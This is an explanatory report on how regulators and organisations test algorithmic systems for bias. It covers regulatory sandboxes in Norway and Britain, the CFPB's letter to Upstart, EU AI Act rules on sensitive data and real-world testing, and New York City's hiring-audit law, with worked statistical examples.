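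NAV first had to decide whether it was worse to call someone to an unnecessary meeting or to miss someone who needed one. People who are called have to attend and can, in the worst case, lose sick pay if they don't. People who aren't called can ask for a meeting, but not everyone on long-term sick leave has the energy to do so. NAV treated the missed meeting as more serious, because the law requires a meeting whenever there is doubt. A tester who agrees would mainly compare how often the model misses people in each group who need a meeting. Amsterdam, where being flagged was a burden, instead compared how often people in each group were wrongly flagged.

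Datatilsynet also pointed out that the model predicts the length of an absence, and a long absence doesn't always mean that a meeting would help. Some pregnant women may be on sick leave for months although a meeting is obviously unnecessary, and the same may be true of people moving from a partial to a full disability pension. Even a perfect prediction of their absences would point towards needless meetings, the same kind of mistake as predicting the cost of care when the goal is to find sick patients. The report raises this as a possibility and doesn't estimate how many people it would affect.

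To compare groups, NAV has to know who belongs to each one. Datatilsynet distinguished between information the model already uses, such as a diagnosis, and information that NAV would add only for the bias test. Adding new information requires a separate legal assessment, and people on sick leave probably don't expect NAV to use details that have nothing to do with the meeting. The report suggests anonymised or synthetic data as a possible solution, but the participants did not explore this in depth. Synthetic data would not remove the difficulty entirely, because creating synthetic people whose ethnicity is realistically related to sick leave requires knowing how the two are related among real people.

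The participants also discussed how much unfairness to tolerate. Datatilsynet thought Norwegian discrimination law leaves little room for setting an acceptable percentage of unfair outcomes. It pointed out that advisers treat people unfairly too, but this is harder to see than a model's unfairness, which can be counted, because it is spread across thousands of separate decisions. It also doubted that a wrong decision about a meeting would be serious enough to count as discrimination, but expected a different answer for models that affect people's benefits. A bias test of the sick-leave model might therefore find a real gap between groups that has no legal consequence.

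The project's main result was about the legal basis for developing the model and had little to do with bias. The English summary, Datatilsynet's *NAV*, concludes that the agency may use AI to support decisions about meetings, but that the law might not allow it to use people's records to develop the model. Without a legal basis for development, NAV could not use the finished model either. Datatilsynet recommended new legislation. When Paul and Åm interviewed Datatilsynet's officials in 2024, the recommendation seemed to have had no effect, which surprised the officials, given NAV's size and political influence.

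### A heart-failure model at a Norwegian hospital

Akershus University Hospital (Ahus) developed a model that reads ECGs (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) to help doctors recognise heart failure. Its sandbox project examined whether such a tool could discriminate, and whether it would be unjust for the tool to diagnose some kinds of patient better than others. The Equality and Anti-Discrimination Ombud was a partner in the project.

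Ranjbar, Skolt and other staff of the hospital and the two authorities published a short joint account, *Fairness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023). They report that data protection law requires fairness but does not define it, and that official guidance is too general to turn into a number. Norway's anti-discrimination act was more useful to them because it lists twelve protected grounds, including gender, ethnicity and age, so testers know which groups to compare. They name four places to look for bias: existing inequalities in healthcare, data collection, the design and deployment of the model, and its misuse.

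The project judged the risk of bias in the ECG model to be low. But Ranjbar and colleagues write that information about the protected grounds is generally unavailable, and that using it may conflict with other rules. Their account gives no error rates for any group, so the low rating reads as an expert opinion about the technology rather than a measurement. It may well be right, but another hospital couldn't check it or compare its own model with it. The account also suggests precautions, including control of the data, monitoring with the option to retrain the model, and training for clinicians.

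Its most debatable idea is that a biased algorithm may still count as fair if patients ultimately receive the same treatment. If the model misses heart failure more often in women, but doctors send every patient with symptoms for an ultrasound anyway, women and men might get the same care. This argument relies heavily on doctors to make up for the model's bias, and those who used the American algorithm for extra care corrected little of its bias. A hospital that relies on this argument has to compare the treatment patients receive, which it can't do by testing the model alone.

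### Skin tone in the British sandbox for medical devices

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in Britain, runs a sandbox called the AI Airlock. It received 51 applications for the second phase, which began in April 2025, and accepted seven products. Bias was the main question for one of them, a DeepX Health tool that sorts suspicious skin lesions by urgency. The company wanted to know how to monitor the tool's performance on different skin tones after launch, and whether data from other countries could help where British data are scarce.

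The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) gives no figures on how well DeepX's tool works on any skin tone. DeepX and three other companies took part in "simulation only", which here means that experts discussed their products in workshops, not that anyone ran the tools on a simulated population.

Workshop participants did ask how to make sure that improving the tool for one group doesn't make it worse for another, but the report leaves the question open. Suppose that among 1,000 people with skin cancer, 900 have lighter skin and 100 have darker skin, and the tool catches 95% of cancers in the first group and 70% in the second. It catches 92.5% overall, which may look acceptable. The company then retrains it with more pictures of darker skin, and it now catches 85% of cancers in that group but only 93% in the other. The gap has shrunk from 25 percentage points to 8,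 but the tool catches 922 cancers instead of 925. A company needs to decide before retraining whether it would accept such a result.

They also discussed whether foreign or synthetic data could make up for a shortage of British patients. If a company has records of only 20 cancer patients with darker skin, and its tool catches 70% of their cancers, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points either way. Adding images from another country would narrow that margin, but clinics there may use different cameras or see patients at a later stage of the disease.

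DeepX explored whether it could agree on the correction in advance, in what regulators call a predetermined change control plan. Such a plan sets out which changes a manufacturer may make to a device, what evidence each change needs, and when to reverse it. Under such a plan, the company could retrain the tool without a full new assessment if monitoring revealed a gap between skin tones. British law did not provide for these plans during the second phase. While MHRA was writing its report, the government published draft regulations that include them, but only for devices that an independent body has to approve.

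The MHRA recommends that manufacturers record which groups their data underrepresent and explain how they will address this after launch. It argues that the evidence available before launch can't reveal some gaps. This is sensible, but it means some patients will be using the tool while the company finds out whether it works for them. A silent run in clinics with many darker-skinned patients could reveal at least the larger gaps earlier.

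Workshop participants also expected people to check a tool's output less carefully once it had proved reliable, which would limit how much doctors can protect patients in the meantime. If a skin tool makes nearly all its mistakes on a small group of patients, doctors will mostly see it being right and may have stopped checking closely by the time one of those patients arrives. A short live pilot would miss this effect because staff would still be cautious.

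The Airlock's most detailed figures come from tests of TORTUS, software that listens to medical consultations and writes the notes, though these tests were not about bias. The company tried two safeguards on artificial data and then on real consultations in a silent run. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026), written by the participating companies, reports that a filter removing invented content cut the share of text that went beyond the software's intended purpose from 2.2% to 0.3% on artificial data, but only from 2.9% to 1.3% on real data. A second safeguard, against instructions that try to manipulate the software, worked well on artificial data but had no significant effect on real data, because real users rarely tried to manipulate it. A remedy for bias could fail in the same way if it is developed on test data injected with a strong, simple bias that hardly occurs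 in practice.

Panakeia, a maker of cancer diagnostics in the same phase, proposed a national reference dataset that would include a representative mix of patients and be independent of any manufacturer. Regulators could use it to compare several products on the same groups. Nobody has decided who would own and maintain it. The Airlock now has funding for three more years, and according to MHRA's *AI Airlock*, a version for AI in mental health opened to applicants on 23 November 2026.

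### The American letter to Upstart

The CFPB, the American consumer finance regulator, published comparisons between groups for Upstart, the lender whose model Relman Colfax later investigated. In September 2017 the CFPB sent Upstart its first no-action letter, a statement that its staff did not intend to recommend enforcement over a specified practice. Upstart used education and employment data alongside ordinary credit records, and wasn't sure how credit discrimination law applied. In return for the letter, it agreed to test its model and report the results. The arrangement wasn't called a regulatory sandbox but worked like one, except that the model was already deciding on real loans.

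In August 2019, the CFPB published results based on figures that Upstart had produced itself. Compared with a traditional lending model, Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants, and the average interest rate on approved loans was 16% lower. Approvals rose by 23% to 29% in every racial, ethnic and sex group tested, and average rates fell by 15% to 17%. The agency said the fair-lending tests had shown no disparities that called for further analysis under the company's compliance plan.

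These results are good news for borrowers, but they are weak evidence about bias. Suppose the traditional model approves 40% of White applicants and 28% of Black applicants, a selection ratio of 0.70. If both rates rise by 27%, they become 51% and 36%. The ratio is still 0.70, and the gap has grown from 12 percentage points to 15. Even if White approvals rose by only 23% and Black approvals by 29%, the ratio would be 0.73, still below the 0.80 threshold of the four-fifths rule. A model can therefore approve more applicants from every group and remain as unequal as the one it replaces. Readers would have needed the approval rates, or at least the ratios, to judge whether Upstart's model was fair, but the CFPB published only its conclusion about them.

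Six months later an advocacy group, the Student Borrower Protection Center, reported a test in which it requested quotes from Upstart for applicants who were identical except for where they had studied. On a five-year loan of $30,000, a graduate of Howard University, which is historically Black, would have paid about $3,500 more than a graduate of New York University. Upstart disputed the finding. The test used only a few invented applicants, and where someone studied can reflect things other than race. The finding is compatible with the CFPB's figures, because Howard graduates could have been better off with Upstart than with a traditional lender and still have paid more than similar graduates of another university.

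This criticism led to the Relman Colfax investigation, which ended in 2024 with the investigators and Upstart still disagreeing about how much accuracy a lender should have to give up for a less discriminatory model. The CFPB had renewed the letter in 2020 and ended it in 2022 at the request of Upstart, which wanted to add variables to its model that the agency needed time to review. A sandbox result applies to one version of a model, and lenders may want to change their models faster than a regulator can test them.

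### How much these reports prove

Companies and agencies volunteer for sandboxes, and regulators choose among them. In its first two rounds, Datatilsynet accepted eight of 46 applicants. Paul and Åm report that it turned away projects that were clearly illegal or had little public value, and that it preferred applicants with staff and time to spare. An organisation that suspects its system of serious bias also has little reason to invite a regulator to examine it. Good results from a sandbox are therefore weak evidence about systems outside it, while bad results are more informative. If an agency as large and well prepared as NAV couldn't find a clear legal basis for developing its model, smaller agencies will probably struggle too.

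The evidence is also rarely independent. Ahus staff helped write the account of their own model. In the Airlock, the regulator helped shape the questions and advised on methods, but MHRA states that the companies ran all the virtual and real-world tests and analysed the results themselves. In Norway, sandbox discussions depend on trust, and Paul and Åm suspect that this may lead the authority to tone down its criticism in public. Their study relies on documents and interviews with three of the authority's officials, so it can't show whether participants felt any such restraint.

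Most projects are also short, at three to six months in Norway. Technical experts in the Airlock thought testing needed six to 12 months, but the second phase allowed about six. In that time, a project team can work out which groups to compare and which law applies, but often can't collect enough cases for the comparison, especially for a minority. Datatilsynet seldom has the resources to check what happens after a project ends.

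Regulators can reasonably answer much of this by saying that they never set out to certify anyone's system. An evaluation that Datatilsynet (2023) commissioned describes the Norwegian sandbox as aiming to encourage ethical and responsible AI from a privacy perspective. Officials told Paul and Åm that a project is "not a compliance check", and that they choose questions whose answers will be useful to many organisations. They also expected the sandbox to help them ask better questions during inspections, though they had no examples yet. The authority's advice isn't binding, and participants remain responsible for obeying the law.

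Legal advice alone can affect whether people are exposed to a system. The Norwegian University of Science and Technology used the sandbox to examine Microsoft's Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's emails and documents, and then decided against fully deploying it. Legal advice also matters for bias testing, because testers who don't know whether the law lets them use data on ethnicity may not test at all. Spain's AI authority published guides for developers in December 2025, after its own pilot sandbox. These guides can spread what a few participants learned, but they aren't evidence that any system passed a test.

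According to an independent evaluation by the research agency Woodnewton, the Airlock's participants were similarly positive about the open discussion, but some found the workshops too theoretical. Participants most consistently asked for clearer guidance and policy changes.

The regulators' reply is weaker when an organisation presents its participation as proof that its system is fair. It also doesn't justify leaving out the numbers when a sandbox does run a system. Norway already makes openness a condition of entry. A regulator could add that any claim about bias must come with the number of people in each group, the error rates with their margins of error, the version of the model, and the name of whoever ran the test. If the participant has no data on a group, the report could state that instead of rating the risk as low. Such a rule might put off some applicants. It may also be harder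 to introduce in the sandboxes that EU countries must set up under the AI Act, since the Norwegian officials expect those sandboxes to be more secretive than their own.

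## What European Union law requires and permits

Norway and Britain chose to set up their sandboxes, but the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires every member state to have one. The Act also requires the developers of many decision systems to examine their data for bias. An amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), has been in force since 27 July 2026. It postpones the duty to look for bias but allows more organisations to use sensitive data when they do.

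Suppose a 15-employee company in Lyon is developing a tool that scores job applications and wants to sell it to employers in several EU countries. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the dates that matter to the company.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the Act, including its rules on testing with real people |
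| 2 August 2027 | Every member state must have a working sandbox |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in listed areas such as hiring, credit and welfare |
| 2 August 2028 | The same duties for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices |

### The duty to examine data for bias

The Act treats software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk, so Article 10 governs the company's data. The company must examine its training, validation and test data for biases likely to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. It must also take suitable measures to detect, prevent and reduce such biases.

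Parts of Article 10 cover the earliest stage of development. The company has to consider what its data are supposed to measure. If it trains the tool on recruiters' past ratings, it needs a reason to believe those ratings reflect how well people would do the job. Under such a rule, the makers of the American hospital algorithm would have had to justify using cost as a measure of need. The data must also suit the place where employers will use the tool, so records of French applicants may not be enough for a tool sold in Poland.

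Article 10 doesn't specify a measure of bias or an acceptable gap. Article 9, on risk management, requires developers to test before launch against measures and thresholds they defined in advance. This makes fairness hacking harder, but developers can still pick an undemanding measure at the start. For example, a tool with a selection ratio of 0.85 meets a threshold of 0.8 even if it rejects qualified applicants from one group twice as often as those from another.

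The company also judges for itself whether its hiring tool complies. The Act doesn't require an outside body to check the tool before the company sells it, although authorities can demand the documentation later and impose fines.

Some companies sell hiring tools that consist of a prompt for a rented language model, which they don't train themselves. When developers don't train a model, Article 10 covers only the test data. Such a company might argue that it isn't responsible for biases in the model's original training data, but it would still need suitable test data.

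Employers who buy the tool have lighter duties. Public bodies, such as city councils, must also assess its effects on fundamental rights before using it, but private employers are mostly exempt from this requirement. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission is collecting comments on a template for these assessments until 15 January 2027, and that the assessments become compulsory on 2 December 2027. The EU's older bans on discrimination in employment already apply to all employers, public and private.

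### The unfinished standard on bias

A developer who wants more precise instructions would normally turn to a harmonised standard. If the developer follows one listed in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume compliance with the part of the Act that the standard covers. The standard on bias, prEN 18283, is still a draft. DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a project page of the German standards body, shows an English version from 2026, and the Luxembourg government's Portail Qualité lists the standard as under development.

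The Commission originally wanted the AI standards by April 2025. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service, only one harmonised standard, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026. The delay was one reason for postponing the duties on high-risk systems.

StandICT.eu's *prEN 18283 AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias* says the draft standard covers bias in data and bias from design choices, such as the choice of algorithm. This includes "bias unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their ...". The word "includes" leaves room for other biases, but a standard built around a company's own specification could let the company comply without testing for disability bias if its specification never listed disability.

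To catch up, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced that AI standards can skip the final vote if the response to the public enquiry is positive. Comments from the enquiry then have to wait for the next version, so a disability organisation could point out such a gap and still see the standard published unchanged.

*Standardised bias?*, an article on the role and limits of standards bodies under the AI Act, notes that the existing European document on treating bias in classification models is only a technical specification. A company can use it as a guide, but following it does not create a presumption that the company complies with the Act.

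### Permission to use sensitive data

To find out whether the tool rejects qualified applicants from an ethnic minority more often than other qualified applicants, the company needs to know who belongs to that minority. EU data protection law generally prohibits processing data on ethnicity, health, religion, sexual orientation and a few other traits, known as special category data. Sex and age are not special category data, so the company can compare men with women, or younger with older applicants, under the ordinary rules.

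Article 4a makes an exception for bias tests. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the official text. Developers of high-risk systems may use special category data as far as this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, with safeguards for people's rights. Ordinary data protection law continues to apply, and the developer must also meet all of these conditions:

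- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- The developer puts technical limits on reuse of the data and protects them with state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes.
- It strictly controls and documents access, so that only authorised people with a duty of confidentiality can see the data.
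- It does not pass the data to other parties or let them have access.
- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed special category data and why other data would not have been enough.

Because the company may use real people's ethnicity only if other data are inadequate, it should start with tests that don't need it. It can run matched cases, but these don't measure how often the tool rejects qualified members of each group. Synthetic applicants might help, but as the tests of privacy-protected data showed, their errors can be large enough to turn a failing selection ratio into a passing one. If the company found errors that large in its own synthetic data, it would have a good argument for using real data. Estimating ethnicity from surnames, as American lenders do, probably wouldn't avoid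 the rule, since an estimate about an identifiable person is likely to count as special category data too.

The ban on sharing complicates bias testing for a hiring tool. Applicants send their CVs to employers, so the company that writes the software may have no data on ethnicity. Employers could adapt Amsterdam's arrangement with the journalists by running the company's tests on their own records and returning only totals for each group.

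Before the amendment, the Act's permission covered only developers of high-risk systems, so it would not have applied to those employers. It now also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, and developers and users of other AI systems and models. They must meet the same conditions, and the suspected bias must be likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to unlawful discrimination. One example in the preamble is tools that score applications for public permits or licences.

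The extension does not require anyone to test. The company in Lyon still has to examine its data under Article 10, but an employer who buys the tool may choose whether to check it on its own applicants. According to the preamble, the permission should apply from the date the Act began to apply so that developers can prepare for the duties that follow, which means the company can start now.

### Does wider use of sensitive data protect people?

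The case for the wider permission is that nobody can correct a gap they cannot see. The Norwegian heart-failure project, for example, had little information on protected groups. An employer can also create a bias that the developer never encounters, for example by setting a stricter threshold than the one the developer tested.

However, an organisation that tests for bias may have to compile a list of people who are disabled, Muslim or gay, which it would otherwise have no reason to keep. A leak, or a later decision to use the list for something else, could hurt the people the test was meant to protect. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the data protection authority found in 2020 that the tax administration had kept records of people's second nationality years after it should have deleted them, and had used nationality when assessing the risk of fraud. The tax administration had not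 collected those records to test for bias, but the case shows how data on people's origins can end up in decisions about them.

Article 4a addresses this danger by limiting reuse of the data and requiring its deletion. But deletion makes it harder to retest a tool after it has been corrected, when it may still be biased. After Amsterdam corrected its model, the bias appeared to change direction on new applicants. A company that has deleted its data on ethnicity cannot check the next version of its tool on the same people, so it has to ask new applicants for the information.

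The permission also relies on each organisation to judge whether synthetic data would be enough. Nobody has to approve that judgement, although a data protection authority can inspect the reasons for it later. Careless organisations may use the permission too freely, and an employer that suspects its system is biased can choose not to check for bias.

Whether a particular test is worth the risk depends partly on its size. Suppose an employer has 20 qualified applicants from a minority, and the tool wrongly rejects five of them. The wrongful rejection rate is 25%, plus or minus about 19 percentage points. Those 20 people would have disclosed their ethnicity for a result that could hardly distinguish a fair tool from a very unfair one. Such a test would be hard to justify as strictly necessary to detect bias. A large bank or a national employment agency, with thousands of cases, could justify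 its test much more easily. For such organisations, the wider permission probably protects more people than it exposes, provided they act on what they find.

### What happens in a regulatory sandbox

If the company isn't sure its reasons for using data on ethnicity are legally sufficient, it can apply to a regulatory sandbox. Article 57 requires each member state to have at least one at national level, on its own or jointly with other states. The amendment postponed the deadline for this from 2 August 2026 to 2 August 2027.

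The new date leaves little time before the duties begin. An authority has up to three months to answer an application, so if the company applied on 2 August 2027, it might not hear until 2 November, one month before Article 10 applies to its tool. A six-month project would then run until the following spring. Member states can open sandboxes earlier, and the Commission encourages pilot projects.

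The company and the authority first agree on a sandbox plan. The European Commission's draft *Commission Implementing Regulation* (December 2025) required the plan to include a timetable, the objectives, the legal requirements to examine, any safeguards the risks called for, and a plan for any testing in real-world conditions. The sandbox plan also had to state whether the system would process personal data. If so, the data protection authority takes part in the supervision.

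During the project, the authority advises the company and helps it identify risks. If the tests reveal a significant risk to fundamental rights that cannot be effectively reduced, the authority can suspend the testing or end the project.

Afterwards the company can ask for written proof of what it successfully did, and the authority writes an exit report on the activities, results and lessons. The draft gave the authority two months for this. Neither document is an approval to sell, but both must be taken into account favourably by market surveillance authorities, which check products already on sale, and by outside bodies that certify products. This should speed up certification by those bodies, which doesn't help a company that assesses its own hiring tool.

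The company remains liable for any damage it causes to others. If the tool unlawfully rejects someone during a live test, that person can seek compensation. But authorities cannot fine the company for breaching the AI Act if it keeps to the plan and the conditions of participation, and follows the authority's guidance in good faith. The same protection applies under data protection law if the data protection authority was actively involved in supervising the project and advised the company on how to comply.

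Article 59 allows some sandbox participants to reuse personal data lawfully collected for another purpose. The system must serve a substantial public interest in a listed area, such as health, transport safety or the quality of public services. The participant must work in an isolated environment, delete the data afterwards, and ensure that the processing does not lead to decisions about the people concerned. The participant can therefore test the system on past cases but cannot use the same data in a live pilot. Article 59 could help a welfare agency in the position of Norway's NAV, which lacked a clear legal basis for training its model on old records. A tool for private employers would usually fall outside the listed areas.

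### The final rules and the data protection supervisor's objections

The Commission adopted Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/2487, its detailed rules for sandboxes, on 10 November 2026 and published it the next day. Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026), a page on a Norwegian site that follows EU legislation, reproduces the preamble.

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions use personal data, commented on a draft in March. It noted that Article 59 has specific rules on reusing personal data for systems in the public interest, but that the Act has none for other systems in a sandbox. To reduce legal uncertainty, it asked the Commission to state in the preamble that sandboxes still need a valid legal basis under data protection law. The final preamble does not say this. The requirement still applies, but a small company without a lawyer could easily miss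 it.

The EDPS also thought the plan should specify which categories of personal data the participant may process, how, and with what safeguards, rather than only state whether the system processes such data. For a bias test, this would mean settling in advance whether the company may use data on ethnicity and where it would keep the data. The EDPS also objected to the draft's use of "economic viability" as a criterion for selecting projects. The AI Act contains no such criterion, and the EDPS doubted that authorities could assess it.

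Its request for more consultation with the bodies that protect fundamental rights may have had some success. The final preamble provides for their involvement, as appropriate, when a project raises issues within their remit. An equality body could therefore help choose which groups to compare, as Norway's ombud did for NAV.

The EDPS also suggested sandboxes for particular technologies, because a sandbox limited to one sector may reveal a problem but not its cause. For example, tests in a sandbox for hiring tools might show that several tools favour the same candidates, but not that they all rely on the same language model. The final preamble mentions only sandboxes for particular sectors.

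### Real testing or only dialogue

Descriptions of these sandboxes differ on what companies do in them. *National Regulatory Sandboxes* (Divissenko, 2026) defines a regulatory sandbox as a supervised space for testing products in real-world conditions before they go on sale. The Bundesnetzagentur also lists testing as a purpose of AI sandboxes, but gives equal prominence to legal certainty and to what authorities can learn.

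The law supports both the view that sandboxes are for testing and the view that they are for discussing legal questions. Article 57 describes a controlled environment for developing, training, testing and validating systems, and allows tests in real-world conditions. But the final preamble, as reproduced by Europalov, asks participants to focus on issues that raise legal uncertainty, and only encourages authorities to offer testing infrastructure or refer companies to it. The preamble does, however, say that lacking a testing environment is a practical challenge that can count in an applicant's favour, which would make little sense if sandboxes were only for discussion.

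The December 2025 draft required the exit report to describe the regulatory issues, how the participants resolved them, and any serious incidents. It did not require the report to give an error rate for any group. The company could discuss which measure of bias to use, never calculate it, and still leave with a favourable report. The British and Norwegian projects suggest that this will be common. The company could get more from the sandbox by having the groups, the measures and the minimum number of cases written into its plan.

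Authorities may also differ in how much testing they can support. An April 2026 briefing on the European Parliament's research blog warns that some will have more resources than others and that companies may choose the less strict sandboxes. The common rules should reduce differences in procedure, but they don't provide statisticians to authorities that lack them.

Sandboxes in other fields sometimes suspend a legal requirement during a test. On 4 December 2026 member states agreed on common principles for regulatory sandboxes in general, and The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026) reports that these sandboxes can include temporary exemptions. The AI Act protects participants in its sandboxes from fines but gives them no general exemption from its requirements.

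### Testing on real applicants outside a sandbox

The company can also test the tool with real applicants outside a sandbox, under Articles 60 and 61. It must submit a plan to the market surveillance authority of the country where the test will take place. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the test counts as approved, unless national law rules out approval by silence. The company must then register the test. The test may last only as long as necessary, up to six months. The company can extend it once, for another six months, if it first notifies the authority and explains why the extension is needed.

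Qualified people must oversee the test, and the company and the employer need an agreement on who is responsible for what. The company is liable for any damage, as it would be in a sandbox, but it doesn't get the sandbox's protection from fines. Authorities can make unannounced inspections, and the company must report serious incidents to them.

Each applicant must give informed consent before taking part, with an exception for law enforcement. The company must explain the purpose and length of the test, the applicant's right to refuse or withdraw without disadvantage, and how to ask for the tool's decision to be reversed or ignored. Applicants who withdraw can also have their data deleted. An employer would therefore need a second way to process applications from people who refuse, and would have to convince applicants that refusing won't count against them.

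Consent protects applicants but can distort the measurement of bias. Suppose 1,000 qualified people from a minority apply, and half of them went to school abroad. The tool wrongly rejects 40% of those who went to school abroad and 10% of the rest, or 25% overall. It wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants from the majority. If 80% of the locally educated minority applicants agree to take part in the test, but only 20% of those educated abroad do, the tester sees 80 wrong rejections among 500 people, or 16%. The measured gap between minority and majority is then six percentage points instead of 15. The company can partly check for this by comparing the people who agreed with anonymous totals for everyone who applied.

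The time limit is a problem for small groups. In the earlier example of a service that handled 100 relevant cases a week, a tester needed 16 months to distinguish a false positive rate of 8% from one of 5%. The Act allows at most 12 months. If only half of the applicants agreed to take part, the same test would take 32 months.

Article 60 also requires that people can effectively reverse and disregard the tool's predictions, recommendations and decisions. In hiring, reversing a rejection is difficult once someone else has the job. Before rejecting anyone, the employer could have a recruiter review every application that the tool ranks low. That would protect applicants, but the test would then measure the tool together with an unusually careful recruiter.

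A silent run avoids the difficulty, because the tool's output never reaches the people who decide. The Act doesn't mention silent runs, but its definition of real-world testing covers temporary tests outside a laboratory or other simulated environment, which seems to include a silent run on incoming applications. If so, the company needs consent even from applicants whose treatment won't change, and loses one of the main advantages of a silent run, the ability to include everyone. The company should ask the authority before it starts.

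Until December 2027, these rules also give companies an incentive to skip testing under Article 60. The testing requires approval and consent, while a company that starts selling its tool without such testing does not yet have to examine its data for bias under Article 10. Data protection and discrimination law still apply in both cases.

The 2026 amendment extended Article 60 from the listed areas, such as hiring, to AI in certain regulated products, including medical devices. A new Article 60a lets member states allow real-world tests of AI in products that have their own approval systems, such as cars and aircraft, if they first set up a framework for the tests and notify the Commission. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing and AI regulatory sandbox* gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for the new testing provisions.

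Tests under Article 60a must meet most of the conditions in Article 60, including consent and the time limit, but not the reversibility condition, presumably because nobody can undo a car's failure to brake. If a car's software recognises people in wheelchairs less reliably than other pedestrians, a test on public roads could injure someone before the tester has enough cases to measure the difference. Developers can look for that kind of bias on a closed track or in simulation first.

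## Rules outside the EU, technical standards and ethics guidance

New York City already requires a published bias audit of employers' hiring software, but it has no special procedure for trying the software on real applicants. This is almost the reverse of the rules for an employer in Lyon. Elsewhere in North America, the duty to test falls mainly on governments, as the table shows.

| Rule | Who must test | Before what | Groups and measures | Who sees the result |
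|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Employers and employment agencies that use automated tools for hiring or promotion | Use of the tool, then every year | Sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of them; selection ratio | Everyone, in a summary on a website |
| Colorado, Senate Bill 26-189 | Nobody | Not applicable | None | There is no test result to see |
| US federal agencies, memorandum M-25-21 | Agencies that use high-impact AI | Deployment | No groups or measures named | Mainly the agency |
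| Canada, Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Federal departments | Launch | Unintended bias in data and model; no measure named | The public sees an impact assessment and some expert reviews |

### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. According to *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a briefing by the law firm DLA Piper, an independent auditor must examine an AI hiring tool every year, the employer must post a summary of the results, and candidates must be told that the tool will assess them.

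The audit centres on the selection ratio, which the city calls the impact ratio. Suppose 900 people apply for jobs at a company and its tool puts 252 of them forward for interviews.

| Category | Applied | Selected | Selection rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 500 | 150 | 30% | 1.00 |
| Women | 400 | 102 | 25.5% | 0.85 |
| White | 700 | 204 | 29.1% | 1.00 |
| Black | 200 | 48 | 24% | 0.82 |
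| White men | 400 | 120 | 30% | 1.00 |
| White women | 300 | 84 | 28% | 0.93 |
| Black men | 100 | 30 | 30% | 1.00 |
| Black women | 100 | 18 | 18% | 0.60 |

The impact ratios for women and for Black applicants overall are both above 0.8, so the tool passes the four-fifths rule on sex and on race. It fails badly for Black women, which the auditor finds only because the city also requires testing of combined categories. De Zwart warned Amsterdam about this kind of gap.

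The audit doesn't cover age or disability. According to Inside Privacy's *NYC Artificial Intelligence Rule to Take Effect July 5, 2023*, the auditor may also leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. Among 10,000 applicants, an excluded category could contain 199 people, enough to reveal a large gap.

Some tools give scores instead of selecting people. For these, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median of all candidates, and compares the shares. If 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply and half of each group scores above the median, the ratio is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the 200 highest scorers, and 150 of them are men, the selection rates are 15% for men and 5% for women, a ratio of 0.33 that the audit would not detect. The paper *Local Law 144* (2023), an early critique of the city's proposed measures for scores, also found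 that they underestimate bias in a range of theoretical examples.

The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.60 and keep using the tool, although rejected applicants could cite the figure in a discrimination case. Federal agencies are less likely to bring such a case because the president ordered them in April 2025 to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules.

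An employer needs the audit before using the tool, but the city normally expects the audit to rely on "historical data", meaning data from the tool's use. An employer that has never used the tool can use other employers' results, according to ADP TotalSource (2026), a payroll company's guide. If there is too little historical data for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data, and the employer must explain why. New York City's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* defines test data as data that isn't historical, so invented applicants or matched cases could apparently qualify.

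Results borrowed from other employers can mislead if those employers interview a much larger share of their candidates. Tests on invented applicants have a similar weakness. *AgentFairBench* (2026) presents its test of AI agents on synthetic profiles as a pre-deployment screen, not a compliance audit, because an audit computes ratios from real applicants. It also checks whether an agent asks for extra evidence about candidates from some groups more often than others, which the city's audits do not check.

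### How many employers comply

Few employers seem to publish audits. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports that only 19 appeared in the law's first six months. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates.

The other employers may not have broken the law, because employers decide for themselves whether it covers them. The law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human conclusion. An employer that gives the score and the interview equal weight has no duty to audit. As the European experiment showed, even loosely followed advice can bias decisions, so this exemption probably covers tools that influence who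 gets hired. The exemption also means that an outsider who finds no audit on an employer's website can't tell whether the employer is exempt or breaking the law.

The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement for the period July 2023 to June 2025 and, according to DLA Piper, called it "ineffective". The responsible department had found one problem in 32 published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75% of those about hiring tools never reached the department.

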